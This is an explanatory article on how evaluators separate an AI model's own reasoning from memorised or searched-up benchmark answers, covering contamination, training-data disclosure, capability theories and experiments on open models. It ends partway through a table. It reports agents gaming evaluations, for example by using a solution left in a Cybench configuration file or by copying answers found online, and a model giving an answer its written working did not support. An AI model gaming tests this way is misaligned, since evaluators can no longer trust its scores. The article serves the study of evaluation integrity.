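# Telling what an AI model can work out from what it has memorised or looked up

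## How models are trained and tested, and what developers disclose

Developers and outside researchers measure what an AI model can do by giving it test questions and counting the correct answers. The model may get an answer right by working the problem out, by reproducing a solution from the text it learned from, or, if it has a search tool, by finding one on the web during the test. All three count equally towards the score. But a model that can work a problem out will probably manage a similar one that nobody has published, while a copied answer gives little reason to expect that.

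A question from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, illustrates the difference. It asks for the probability that a randomly chosen subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. Contestants write the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and submit m + n.

Working it out takes a few lines. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies if it contains at least one multiple of 81 and at least one multiple of 25. Twelve of the divisors are not multiples of 81, so the solver subtracts the 2¹² subsets made up only of those. Ten are not multiples of 25, so the solver subtracts another 2¹⁰. Eight are multiples of neither, so their 2⁸ subsets have been subtracted twice and must be added back once. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024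 + 256 = 27,904 subsets. The fraction 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, and the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, also answered 237, but its working did not lead to that number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the model, includes the transcript. The model reached 27,904 and then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which it had already removed in earlier subtractions. This left 27,903/32,768. The model then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237, though the sum is 60,671. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Anthropic read the jump as a sign of memorisation and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data. The transcript alone does not rule out that the model did the right calculation without writing it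 down.

With a search tool, the same model could have searched for the wording of the question, opened a site that posts AIME solutions, and copied the answer without needing to work it out or remember it.

### From text to answers

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over it. At each point, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next a little more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training repeats this process over an enormous amount of text to lower the average penalty.

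Training can lower the penalty on the "237" at the end of a worked solution by producing weights that carry out the counting argument, or weights that simply link the question's wording to that number. Nothing in the finished weights marks which happened. A model's parametric knowledge is everything it can produce from its weights alone, including both general methods and memorised strings.

After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model. People or other models rate its answers, or a program checks its solutions to practice tasks, and further training adjusts the weights so that its answers score higher. All of this material counts as training data, so a test question can enter as a practice task during fine-tuning, as well as on a web page in the first stage.

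The training cutoff is the date after which material is supposed to be absent from the training data. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5. On June 12 of that year, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Because this happened after the cutoff, Opus 5 could not have learned about it in training. Anthropic therefore added a notice about it to the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. The model can discuss the suspension because it can read the notice, much as it can discuss a page it has just opened.

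A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. Evaluators run the model on every task, often several times, and report the share it gets right. They may test it closed-book, with no outside sources, or open-book, with a tool such as web search. Closed-book testing stops a model from looking things up, but the model can still recall what it memorised in training. On the 2025 AIME, Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% without tools, averaged over five runs, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the figure.

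For open-book tests, the model usually runs as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program lets it act in steps. The model writes a search query, and the program runs it and adds the results to the text in front of the model. The model picks a result, asks for the page, reasons about what it has read, and then searches again or answers. In one test of Opus 4.5, each search returned at most five results, with excerpts of up to 2,048 characters, and a second tool fetched whole documents. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and everything it finds arrives as text. Evaluators who keep the transcript, the record of the agent's searches, pages and actions, can check what it opened, whereas training leaves no such record for a particular answer.

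### How answers leak

Training contamination occurs when the training data contains test questions, answers or close variants. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves such material while it is being tested. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes the same distinction and points out that answers can leak during a test even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

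The training cutoff limits what a model could have memorised, but a model with web access can also look up material posted any time before the test. Suppose a model's training data end in June and a mathematician writes a new question in October. The question cannot be in the weights, but once someone posts a solution in November, any agent with web access can find it. A benchmark that was clean in its first week for tests that allow web access may therefore not be clean a month later, even if the model has not changed.

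Agents can sometimes look up answers even without an internet connection. CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution to one task in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, in a configuration file accidentally left accessible to them.

It can also be unclear whether a model's training data includes material from around its cutoff date. ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, uses new problems each month, drawn from the abstracts of recent papers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one underlying model with two sets of safeguards), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 solved 91.33% of the 49 problems from June 2026 without tools. The model's training cutoff is also June 2026, so some of the abstracts may have entered its training data, a risk that a July set would have avoided. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and said it had not checked.

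Contamination of either kind shows only that the answer was available to the model (exposure). Further evidence is needed to tell whether the model used the answer (use) and whether it would have failed without it (dependence).

### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Searching the training data for the test questions would do much to show whether a model worked out its answers or memorised them. Outsiders cannot do this for a proprietary model, whose weights and training data are not public.

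Developers withhold details of their training data partly for commercial reasons, because the choice and mixture of data affect how good a model is and competitors would like to know them. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing how it had built the dataset. Copyright is another reason. Authors and news publishers have sued several developers for training on their work without permission, and a full list of sources would help future plaintiffs.

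Size is a problem even for those with full access. Large training sets run to trillions of tokens, so developers look for test material with programs, and the programs miss things. Anthropic described three filters for Opus 4.5:

- The first dropped documents containing five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- The second compared overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped documents that shared more than 40% of them with a test.
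- The third looked for canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters that some test authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them.

An AIME problem can get through the filters in several ways. A forum page about a single problem has only one pair, fewer than the five needed to trigger the filter. Changing a single token alters every 20-token run that contains it, so a reworded problem can fall below the 40% threshold. A question retyped on a blog no longer includes its canary. Anthropic also inspected the data by hand after filtering and reported low contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. But the filters failed on AIME, and the company named differences in formatting as one cause.

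The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies must give the main types of data, the names of large public datasets, and a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. Lawmakers wanted to help copyright holders enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets. Someone checking for contamination can learn from such a summary that a mathematics forum was among the sources, but not whether the thread with the divisors of 2025 was filtered out.

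Developers have been voluntarily disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores them out of 100 on what they make public. In its December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

System cards differ in how much they disclose about training data, even within one company. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed public web material up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. It also spent several pages on the filters and their failures. The September 2026 card is briefer, listing only public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Its table of contents has no section on removing test material from the training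 data. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between earlier training summaries and the one in the card for the successor models, released in November.

The September card gives more detail about search. For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test, listed them in an appendix, had another model review every transcript, and marked answers wrong when it confirmed that the agent had retrieved them from such a source. Readers can therefore judge the precautions against contamination through search in some detail, but have to take those against contamination in training largely on trust.

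### A correction that changed what a graph meant

The case of Opus 4.5 and a benchmark called ARC-AGI-1 showed how much one sentence of disclosure can matter. The benchmark's tasks are puzzles on coloured grids. The model sees two or three examples in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another, and must apply the rule to a new grid. The public puzzles are divided into a training set for practice and a test set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also keeps a semi-private set of puzzles, which it does not publish but uses to test companies' models.

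In the first version of the card, Anthropic said it had trained the model only on the public training set, and it included a graph of scores on the public test set. Readers would have assumed that the graph showed performance on unfamiliar puzzles. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to say that it had reshuffled the public training and test sets together and trained on the result. The puzzles in the graph therefore came from the same pool as the training puzzles, so high scores on them could partly reflect memory.

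Anthropic replaced the graph with the foundation's results on the semi-private set, on which it had not trained. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% there with its largest allowance of reasoning, so the claim of strong performance still held, with better evidence. The new score still includes any effect of practice on puzzles of the same kind. The company reported no training aimed specifically at ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, where the model scored 37.6%. Because the two tests differ in difficulty, the gap between the scores can't be used to measure how much that practice helped.

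Outsiders could not have found the error from the scores, because a graph of the results looks the same whether or not the model was trained on the puzzles. The public learned which was the case only because Anthropic checked its own statement and published the change.

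## What "a model's own capability" can mean

Anthropic's correction established that Opus 4.5 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but not how much of the score on the withdrawn graph came from memory. A model can train on a puzzle and still solve it by working out the rule.

A model can be exposed to an answer without using it, and it can use an answer without depending on it if it could have succeeded anyway. The AIME problem about the divisors of 2025 illustrates both cases. A model may have trained on a page with the official solution but be unable to reproduce it, perhaps because the page appeared only once among trillions of tokens. If that model reaches 237 by counting the subsets, it was exposed to the answer but didn't use it. In the second case, an agent finds the solution online and copies it. If evaluators then run the same model with the search tool switched off and it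 counts the subsets correctly, the agent used the page but didn't depend on it.

The Opus 4.5 transcript is fairly good evidence that the model used a memorised answer, because its written sum did not lead to 237. It is weaker evidence that the model depended on that answer. The model had already reached the correct count of 27,904 before it made a mistake, and its faulty fraction would have given 60,671, which is far too large for an AIME answer. Without a memorised 237, it might have gone back and found the mistake.

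Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns how the model would have answered without a source it actually had. Evaluators can block a page the agent opened and run the task again, but to test a page in the training data they would have to train another model without it. Even a rerun can mislead if the model had the answer from two sources. An agent that has memorised 237 and also looks it up will still answer 237 after evaluators block the website, though it might fail without both sources.

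### From recall to derivation

A model can take a lot or a little from a published solution. At one extreme is recall, where the wording of the question is enough for the model to produce "237". Adaptation comes next. Suppose the question asks about 2023 instead, which is 7 × 17² and has six divisors. A model that remembers the worked solution can keep its layout and change the numbers: 64 − 16 − 8 + 4 = 44 subsets, a probability of 44/64 = 11/16, and an answer of 27.

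Transfer goes further by applying the same method to a different kind of problem. Counting the eight-character passwords that contain at least one digit and at least one capital letter has nothing to do with divisors, but it can also be done by subtracting two groups and adding back their overlap. Derivation from basics goes furthest, because a model that had never encountered the method would have to identify that it had subtracted the overlap twice and work out the correction.

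These are regions on one scale, with no sharp line between them. An examiner could start from the original AIME problem and change it a little at a time, first replacing "divisors" with "factors", then 2025 with 2023, then choosing a number with three prime factors, so that the calculation needs eight terms instead of four. The examiner would struggle to say which change turned adaptation into transfer. The far end of the scale is also unclear, because even a derivation from basics relies on things the solver once learned, such as how to factorise a number.

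The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, "Blockhead", that holds intelligent conversations by pure recall, looking up every input in a giant database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally like this. The models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that is absent from their training data.

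A more careful sceptic would say that the models interpolate, succeeding on cases similar enough to their training examples and becoming unreliable on less similar ones. This claim depends on what counts as similar, because the 2023 problem shares almost every word with the original, while the password problem shares only its method.

There is also reason to expect a model's weights to contain a mixture of stored strings and general methods. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a system that has to summarise the patterns in a huge body of text does better if it represents some of the abstract structure behind them. Training a model to reproduce text can therefore produce both, and the model may use them together in one answer.

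### What one score leaves open

Suppose a model scores 80% on a closed-book benchmark. Let c be the share of questions whose answers it memorised, m its accuracy on those questions, and g its accuracy on the rest. The score S is the weighted average of the two accuracies:

S = c·m + (1 − c)·g

Solving for g gives:

g = (S − c·m) / (1 − c)

Suppose the model gets every memorised question right, so m = 1. Then g is 0.80 if it memorised none of the answers, 0.40/0.60 (about 0.67) if it memorised 40%, and 0.10/0.30 (about 0.33) if it memorised 70%. If it memorised 80%, it could have failed every unfamiliar question and still got the same score. An outsider who sees only S has one equation with three unknowns, and a larger test or more runs won't determine them.

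An agent with a search tool adds two more unknowns. Let r be the share of questions that the model had not memorised but whose answers it found during the test, and l its accuracy on those:

S = c·m + r·l + (1 − c − r)·g

With c = 0.4, r = 0.2 and perfect accuracy on both groups, a score of 0.80 leaves g at 0.20/0.40, or 0.50.

Which of these terms is unwanted depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic tried to keep looked-up answers out of the score. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how well agents search, so memorised answers were the problem. An agent may appear to have found an obscure fact that it recited from memory, which they called "attribution ambiguity". They therefore wrote questions about invented future events and had another model generate the search results,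 so that there was no real answer to memorise.

Even with every value known, the formula does not show whether the model would have solved the memorised questions anyway. Let h be the accuracy the model would have had on those questions if it had not memorised the answers. With c = 0.4 and g = 0.67, the score without memorisation would be 0.4h + 0.40, which could be anything from 0.40 to 0.80. If the memorised questions were as hard as the others, h would equal g and the score would be about 0.67. That assumption is risky, because the most widely circulated answers may belong to easy textbook exercises or to famously hard problems.

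Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, trace this kind of difficulty to the way evaluators read scores. A score is an inference, they argue, and it presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable. Most AI evaluations tacitly use classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Averaging repeated tests can correct for it, as Anthropic did with five runs on AIME, but not for a memorised answer, which raises the score every time. Jo and Wilson add terms to the equation for systematic shifts, such as those caused by a question's phrasing. These terms could also cover an advantage on the exact published wording.

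Under other theories from educational testing, the same answers can mean different things. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the tester lists the skills that each question calls for. A test-taker needs all of them under an "and" rule, or any one of them under an "or" rule. If recall and reasoning are alternative routes to 237, the "or" rule applies, and a correct answer shows only that the AI model had at least one of them. The tester could instead list reasoning as the only skill and count recall as a shortcut, for which cognitive diagnostic models include a separate probability. Jo and Wilson do not choose among the theories. They want evaluators to state which one they are using, so that readers know what a higher score would mean.

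### Weights, system or setting

To correct a score for outside help, an evaluator has to decide what counts as outside. Suppose one programmer fixes a bug after reading the documentation for a software library. Another has to fix a bug in an old version of the library, and downloads the current version and copies the maintainers' later fix. A student in an exam writes out a proof they memorised but didn't understand.

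One position is that a capability belongs to the weights alone. The weights stay the same when a developer moves a model from a chat window to a coding tool, so a finding about them should carry over between products. Harding and Sharadin take this position, identifying a language model with its core function, the next-token prediction that its weights compute. They treat the prompt, the tools and the rule for picking tokens as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting antiques.

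On this view, the copied repair shows almost nothing about the second programmer except that they can find things. The first programmer deserves more credit for working out a repair that the documentation did not contain. A strict closed-book test would not measure that ability, because it would also take away the documentation.

Weights produce no text without software to run them and a rule for choosing tokens, and Harding and Sharadin accept that their choice of boundary is largely a convention. Their position is also of little help with the student who has memorised a proof. The proof is in the student's head just as a memorised answer is in the weights, so both count as the test-taker's own, and a closed-book test rules out neither.

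The rival view is that capability belongs to the whole system, including its tools. This suits a user who never runs the model on its own, and a regulator worried about what someone could do with the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) takes this view when it defines capabilities by what an "AI system", and not just a model, can do and how well. On this view, the programmer with the documentation clearly counts as capable, as would an accountant with a calculator.

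But the programmer who copied the repair also passes, and that success depended on the maintainers publishing it. If they publish it in November, the same system fails in October and succeeds in November, with no change to its weights or software. Defenders of the position can reply that the web is not part of the system, but then they need a rule for deciding what is part of it.

Harding and Sharadin offer a rule for deciding what counts as part of the model, although they themselves draw the boundary at the core function. It makes sense to treat a component as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all tests of that model. A standard search program could qualify, but the contents of the web would not, because they change every day.

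A third position defines capability relative to the setting that a test should represent. CAISI applies this idea when it counts a solution as contaminated if the agent drew on information that the evaluators did not intend it to use and that the realistic setting would not offer. An agent can fairly read documentation, since programmers have it at work, but it cannot fairly copy the later repair, since programmers cannot normally see in advance how someone else will solve the exact problem they are working on.

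Whether an agent has cheated does not depend on its motives. CAISI's *Background* focuses on the evaluator's intent, because an unintended route to the answer spoils the measurement even if the agent does not know that a page is off limits. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* therefore defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators built it.

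This position separates the two programmers better than the others do, and it has official support beyond CAISI. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start and, as far as practical, match the conditions of use. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

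The drawback is that evaluators can no longer report a single capability for a model. Two evaluators with different settings in mind can reach different verdicts on the same transcript, and both can be right. In real work, a programmer whose bug has already been fixed in a newer version of the library should often install that version, and an employer might be annoyed by one who didn't check. So in a test of how well an agent maintains a company's software, finding the official fix could be the right behaviour.

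In one hacking test, CAISI at first told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although human researchers would routinely download the program's source code. It now allows the download but still forbids published attack code and detailed analyses of the flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition, and that overly strict rules can distort a result as much as lax ones. Even so, CAISI chose to run its coding tests fully offline, which blocks access to the later repair and to any documentation that is only on the web.

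CAISI's criterion doesn't settle the student's case, because it concerns information that an agent reaches during a test, and the student looked nothing up. Considering the exam's purpose helps a little. The student has shown that they can state a standard proof, which is enough if the exam is meant to test that, but the examiners have learned very little about who can prove things. Chollet's work and Harding and Sharadin's both help explain why.

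### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, argues that a machine's skill at a task isn't evidence of general ability in the way a person's is. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably using general abilities that would help with other things. But a machine's developers can "buy" the skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing their own knowledge of the game into the program or by supplying so many examples that the machine rarely meets anything new.

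His example of the second way is a lookup table. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and returns the action stored with it. Its ability to handle new situations never improves, however much data it holds. But developers can generate as many examples of a video game as they like, so they can fill the table until it plays that game well, though it would still be useless at any other.

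OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet took this as a sign that its skill came from the amount of training rather than from an ability to adapt to new situations.

He makes a similar point about hand-written programs. If an engineer solves an intelligence-test puzzle and codes the solution, the intelligence was the engineer's. The program, he writes, is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof. Much the same applies to the student who learned the proof by heart, because the reasoning in it was someone else's.

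Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of what it has to learn. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as shifting attention from the results of training to the process. Chollet also grades how far a system can generalise beyond what it has encountered. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as one that uses 2023 in place of 2025. Broad generalisation covers a family of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

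Chollet also distinguishes tasks that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers. This matters for contamination because developers may have prepared the system for a kind of task even if it has never seen the task itself. The semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for instance, were new to Opus 4.5, but Anthropic knew that kind of puzzle well. Chollet's stricter test, developer-aware generalisation, requires the task to be new to both the system and its developers.

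Critics have questioned the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) raises a practical difficulty. People may be born with some structure for learning language, and a model starts with whatever its designers built in, so comparing the two requires deciding how much experience the built-in structure is worth. To address this, Chollet built ARC on a small set of assumptions close to those that humans have from birth, which makes comparison easier within that kind of puzzle.

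The main objection to using learning efficiency to judge what a model can do is that efficiency and capability are different quantities. A model that needed trillions of tokens to learn how to prove unfamiliar theorems learned inefficiently, but it can prove them. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done, as with a machine built only to play chess. His argument works best as a warning about what can be inferred from a score. To act on that warning, an evaluator needs to know how much relevant experience the system had, and outsiders can't find that out for a proprietary model.

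### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin ask a question closer to the evaluator's. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and is nearly always right. But he has seen every vase in the test before and memorised its label. He can recognise vases he has seen, but the test gives no evidence that he can detect a forgery.

Their account adapts an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities, that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On this account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The quotation marks are theirs, and the account doesn't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers when addition explains its output better than any alternative, such as repeating a number from the prompt or reciting a stored answer.

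The evaluator tests which explanation is better by changing the question. The output should change when the change matters to the task, and only then. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding will answer 58 instead of 57. If "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", it will still answer 57.

The divisors problem allows the same check. Replacing 2025 with 2023 should change the answer from 237 to 27, while a paraphrase should leave it at 237. A model that gives 237 for both numbers is probably reciting. The evaluator discards outputs that fail such checks and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest. If few outputs remain, there is little evidence for or against the capability.

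On this account, whether someone has an ability can also depend on the setting. Kevin could work honestly for an auctioneer who only ever handles vases Kevin has memorised. He would have the ability in that job, though not in general. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers is reliable as long as nobody asks it anything new.

Harding and Sharadin raise an objection to their own account involving a model that cannot try. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. They sketch a repair that would also require some action practically available to the model that would bring about the result.

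A more serious objection for the study of memorisation is that the same behaviour can fit several explanations. A model that has memorised the structure of the AIME solution will pass the 2023 check by filling in new numbers, so the check rules out recall of the answer but not adaptation of a memorised solution. More distant variants would be stronger evidence, but, as a referee of the paper observed, nobody knows how much a question must be reworded before memorised data stops helping.

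It is even harder to test whether a student understands a proof. If the student recited Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, an examiner could ask for a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which a modified version of Euclid's argument proves. A student who succeeds has probably understood something, but one who fails may have been reciting, or may have understood the original proof and found the new theorem too difficult.

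Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may have to examine and alter a model's internal workings to settle such cases. When the training data are secret, they suggest giving the model part of a test item to see whether it can complete the rest from memory. They consider such tests fallible, and see this as a reason for developers to be more open about their data.

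## Evidence from models whose training data are open or controlled

A few developers publish the text they train on. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does so for its Olmo models, so anyone can search the data to see whether it contains a test question. Researchers can also train one model on data that includes the test questions and answers, and an otherwise identical model on data that doesn't. The difference in scores measures how much that exposure helped.

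### Matching runs of words

Researchers usually search training data for test questions by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Take the question "How many positive divisors does the number 2025 have?" and let n be 4. A program removes the capitals and punctuation and slides a four-word window along the nine words, which gives six runs, from "how many positive divisors" to "the number 2025 have". The program stores these runs in an index, slides the same window over every training document, and flags any document that contains a stored run.

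A forum post that quotes the question contains all six runs. If the post has "factors" instead of "divisors", only two remain. None appear in a post containing "count the factors of 2025" or in the German version, "Wie viele positive Teiler hat die Zahl 2025?" A page with the question "Does the number 2025 bring good luck?" matches one run by accident.

A larger n reduces accidental matches but makes the search easier to evade. With n = 8, the question has only two runs, and both contain "divisors", so changing that one word hides the copy completely. With n = 13, the question is too short to have any runs.

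OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 was among the first to look for contamination this way, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI had tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI therefore separated the "clean" questions in each benchmark, which had no match in the training data, from the "dirty" ones, and checked how the model scored on the clean questions alone. Other developers adopted the method. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used it for Llama 3 and estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 percentage points on the common-sense benchmark PIQA and 14 on another, HellaSwag. Such estimates are rough, because the clean questions may be harder or easier than the dirty ones, and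 a reworded question counts as clean.

Developers still rely on n-grams. The team behind K2-Horizon, a group of open models from November 2026, scanned all its training data for matching runs of eight tokens. The program extended each match token by token and scored documents lower if they contained only the question and not the answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes contamination as rare and most of the removed matches as near-exact copies. But this method is best at finding near-exact copies, and the developers acknowledge that it misses paraphrases and translations, so the result is weak evidence about how common reworded copies are.

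### The same question in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for the copies that word matching misses. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, including all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. For each test question, a language model then judged 100 of the closest matches from each dataset.

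A training item counted as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For instance, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different procedure. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

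Filters that developers have described publicly would have removed few of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the filters that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 and found that these caught 0.78% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP duplicates. Matching runs of 13 words, as in the GPT-3 paper, caught 6.09% and 0.10%. All the methods together caught 10.87% and 0.57%.

Some of this may not count as contamination. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and few people would say that a student who had practised it knew the exam in advance. A model that learns the procedure from one program and applies it in another is adapting or transferring what it learned, at least to some degree. The search shows that MBPP questions are not new to Olmo 3, but it doesn't show that the model recites the answers.

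To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, whether the model trained on exact copies or on rewritten versions. It rose just as much on the half of the benchmark they had held back. On a separate set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model got better at one benchmark without getting better at similar tasks. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles, so they might have been too hard for a modest improvement to show.

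On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied questions but only 2.4 on the others. Rewritten versions raised it by 8.7 points on the questions they were based on and 7.2 on the others. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model was learning to program more than it was memorising the test. Some of the gains may also come from the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had written.

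The team then tried a dose closer to the one it had found in Olmo 3's data, with four rewritten versions of each puzzle per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than their clean twins. But the team did this for 125 puzzles at once, so the rewritten versions made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for one benchmark. Part of Olmo 3's gap also arose because its clean twin got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

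### Tracing an answer back to training text

The search can also start from what a model writes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that compares an Olmo model's output with trillions of training tokens. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. A program can find a phrase by checking the middle of the index, discarding the wrong half and repeating, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

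For each word in the output, the tool finds the longest run of words starting at that word that also appears in the training data. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A reader can open the matching documents and see whether they discuss Dion or only share a phrase.

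Small changes can hide a source here too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on programs whose variables the researchers had renamed. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many unrelated programs shared. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

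A model can reproduce a passage that no exact search would find in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated an earlier experiment in which models complete texts word for word without having trained on those exact texts. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 74.4% of the sequences. A failed search therefore does not rule out memory, and finding a passage shows only that it was in the training data, not that the model used it to answer.

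### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion parameters, and documented the sources of its roughly 27 trillion training tokens. One source, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Soon after, people examining the published dataset noticed that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Some came from GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers report most often, and appeared in both English and machine-translated German.

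The consortium confirmed the finding and explained the cause in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). GPQA has no practice questions. The whole test is a single file set, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's program selected data by that label, so it selected the test as practice material. An audit found three more benchmarks with the same problem, though the consortium had not reported scores on any of them.

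Nobody had noticed anything unusual in the scores. During the second phase of training, which included QA-base, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. This 11.1-point gain was unremarkable beside gains of 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Without a second model trained on the same data minus the GPQA questions, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from them.

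The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each source against a list of approved practice sets and searches the final mixture for n-grams from its tests. The list is probably the more important check, because the leaked questions were reworded or translated, and an n-gram search can miss such changes.

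*German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that project members cite the episode as evidence that openness works, because outsiders could find the error only if the data were published. It also reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test questions it had kept private. This is useful support for the other scores, although Ellamind is not independent of the project.

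### Adding test questions on purpose

To find out how much exposure matters, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of small models. They inserted some questions 4, 12 or 144 times at random points and left 10,000 out. They also removed near-duplicates, so that training on one question would not give away another. The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, after training on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model, makes good use of a fixed computing budget.

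| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
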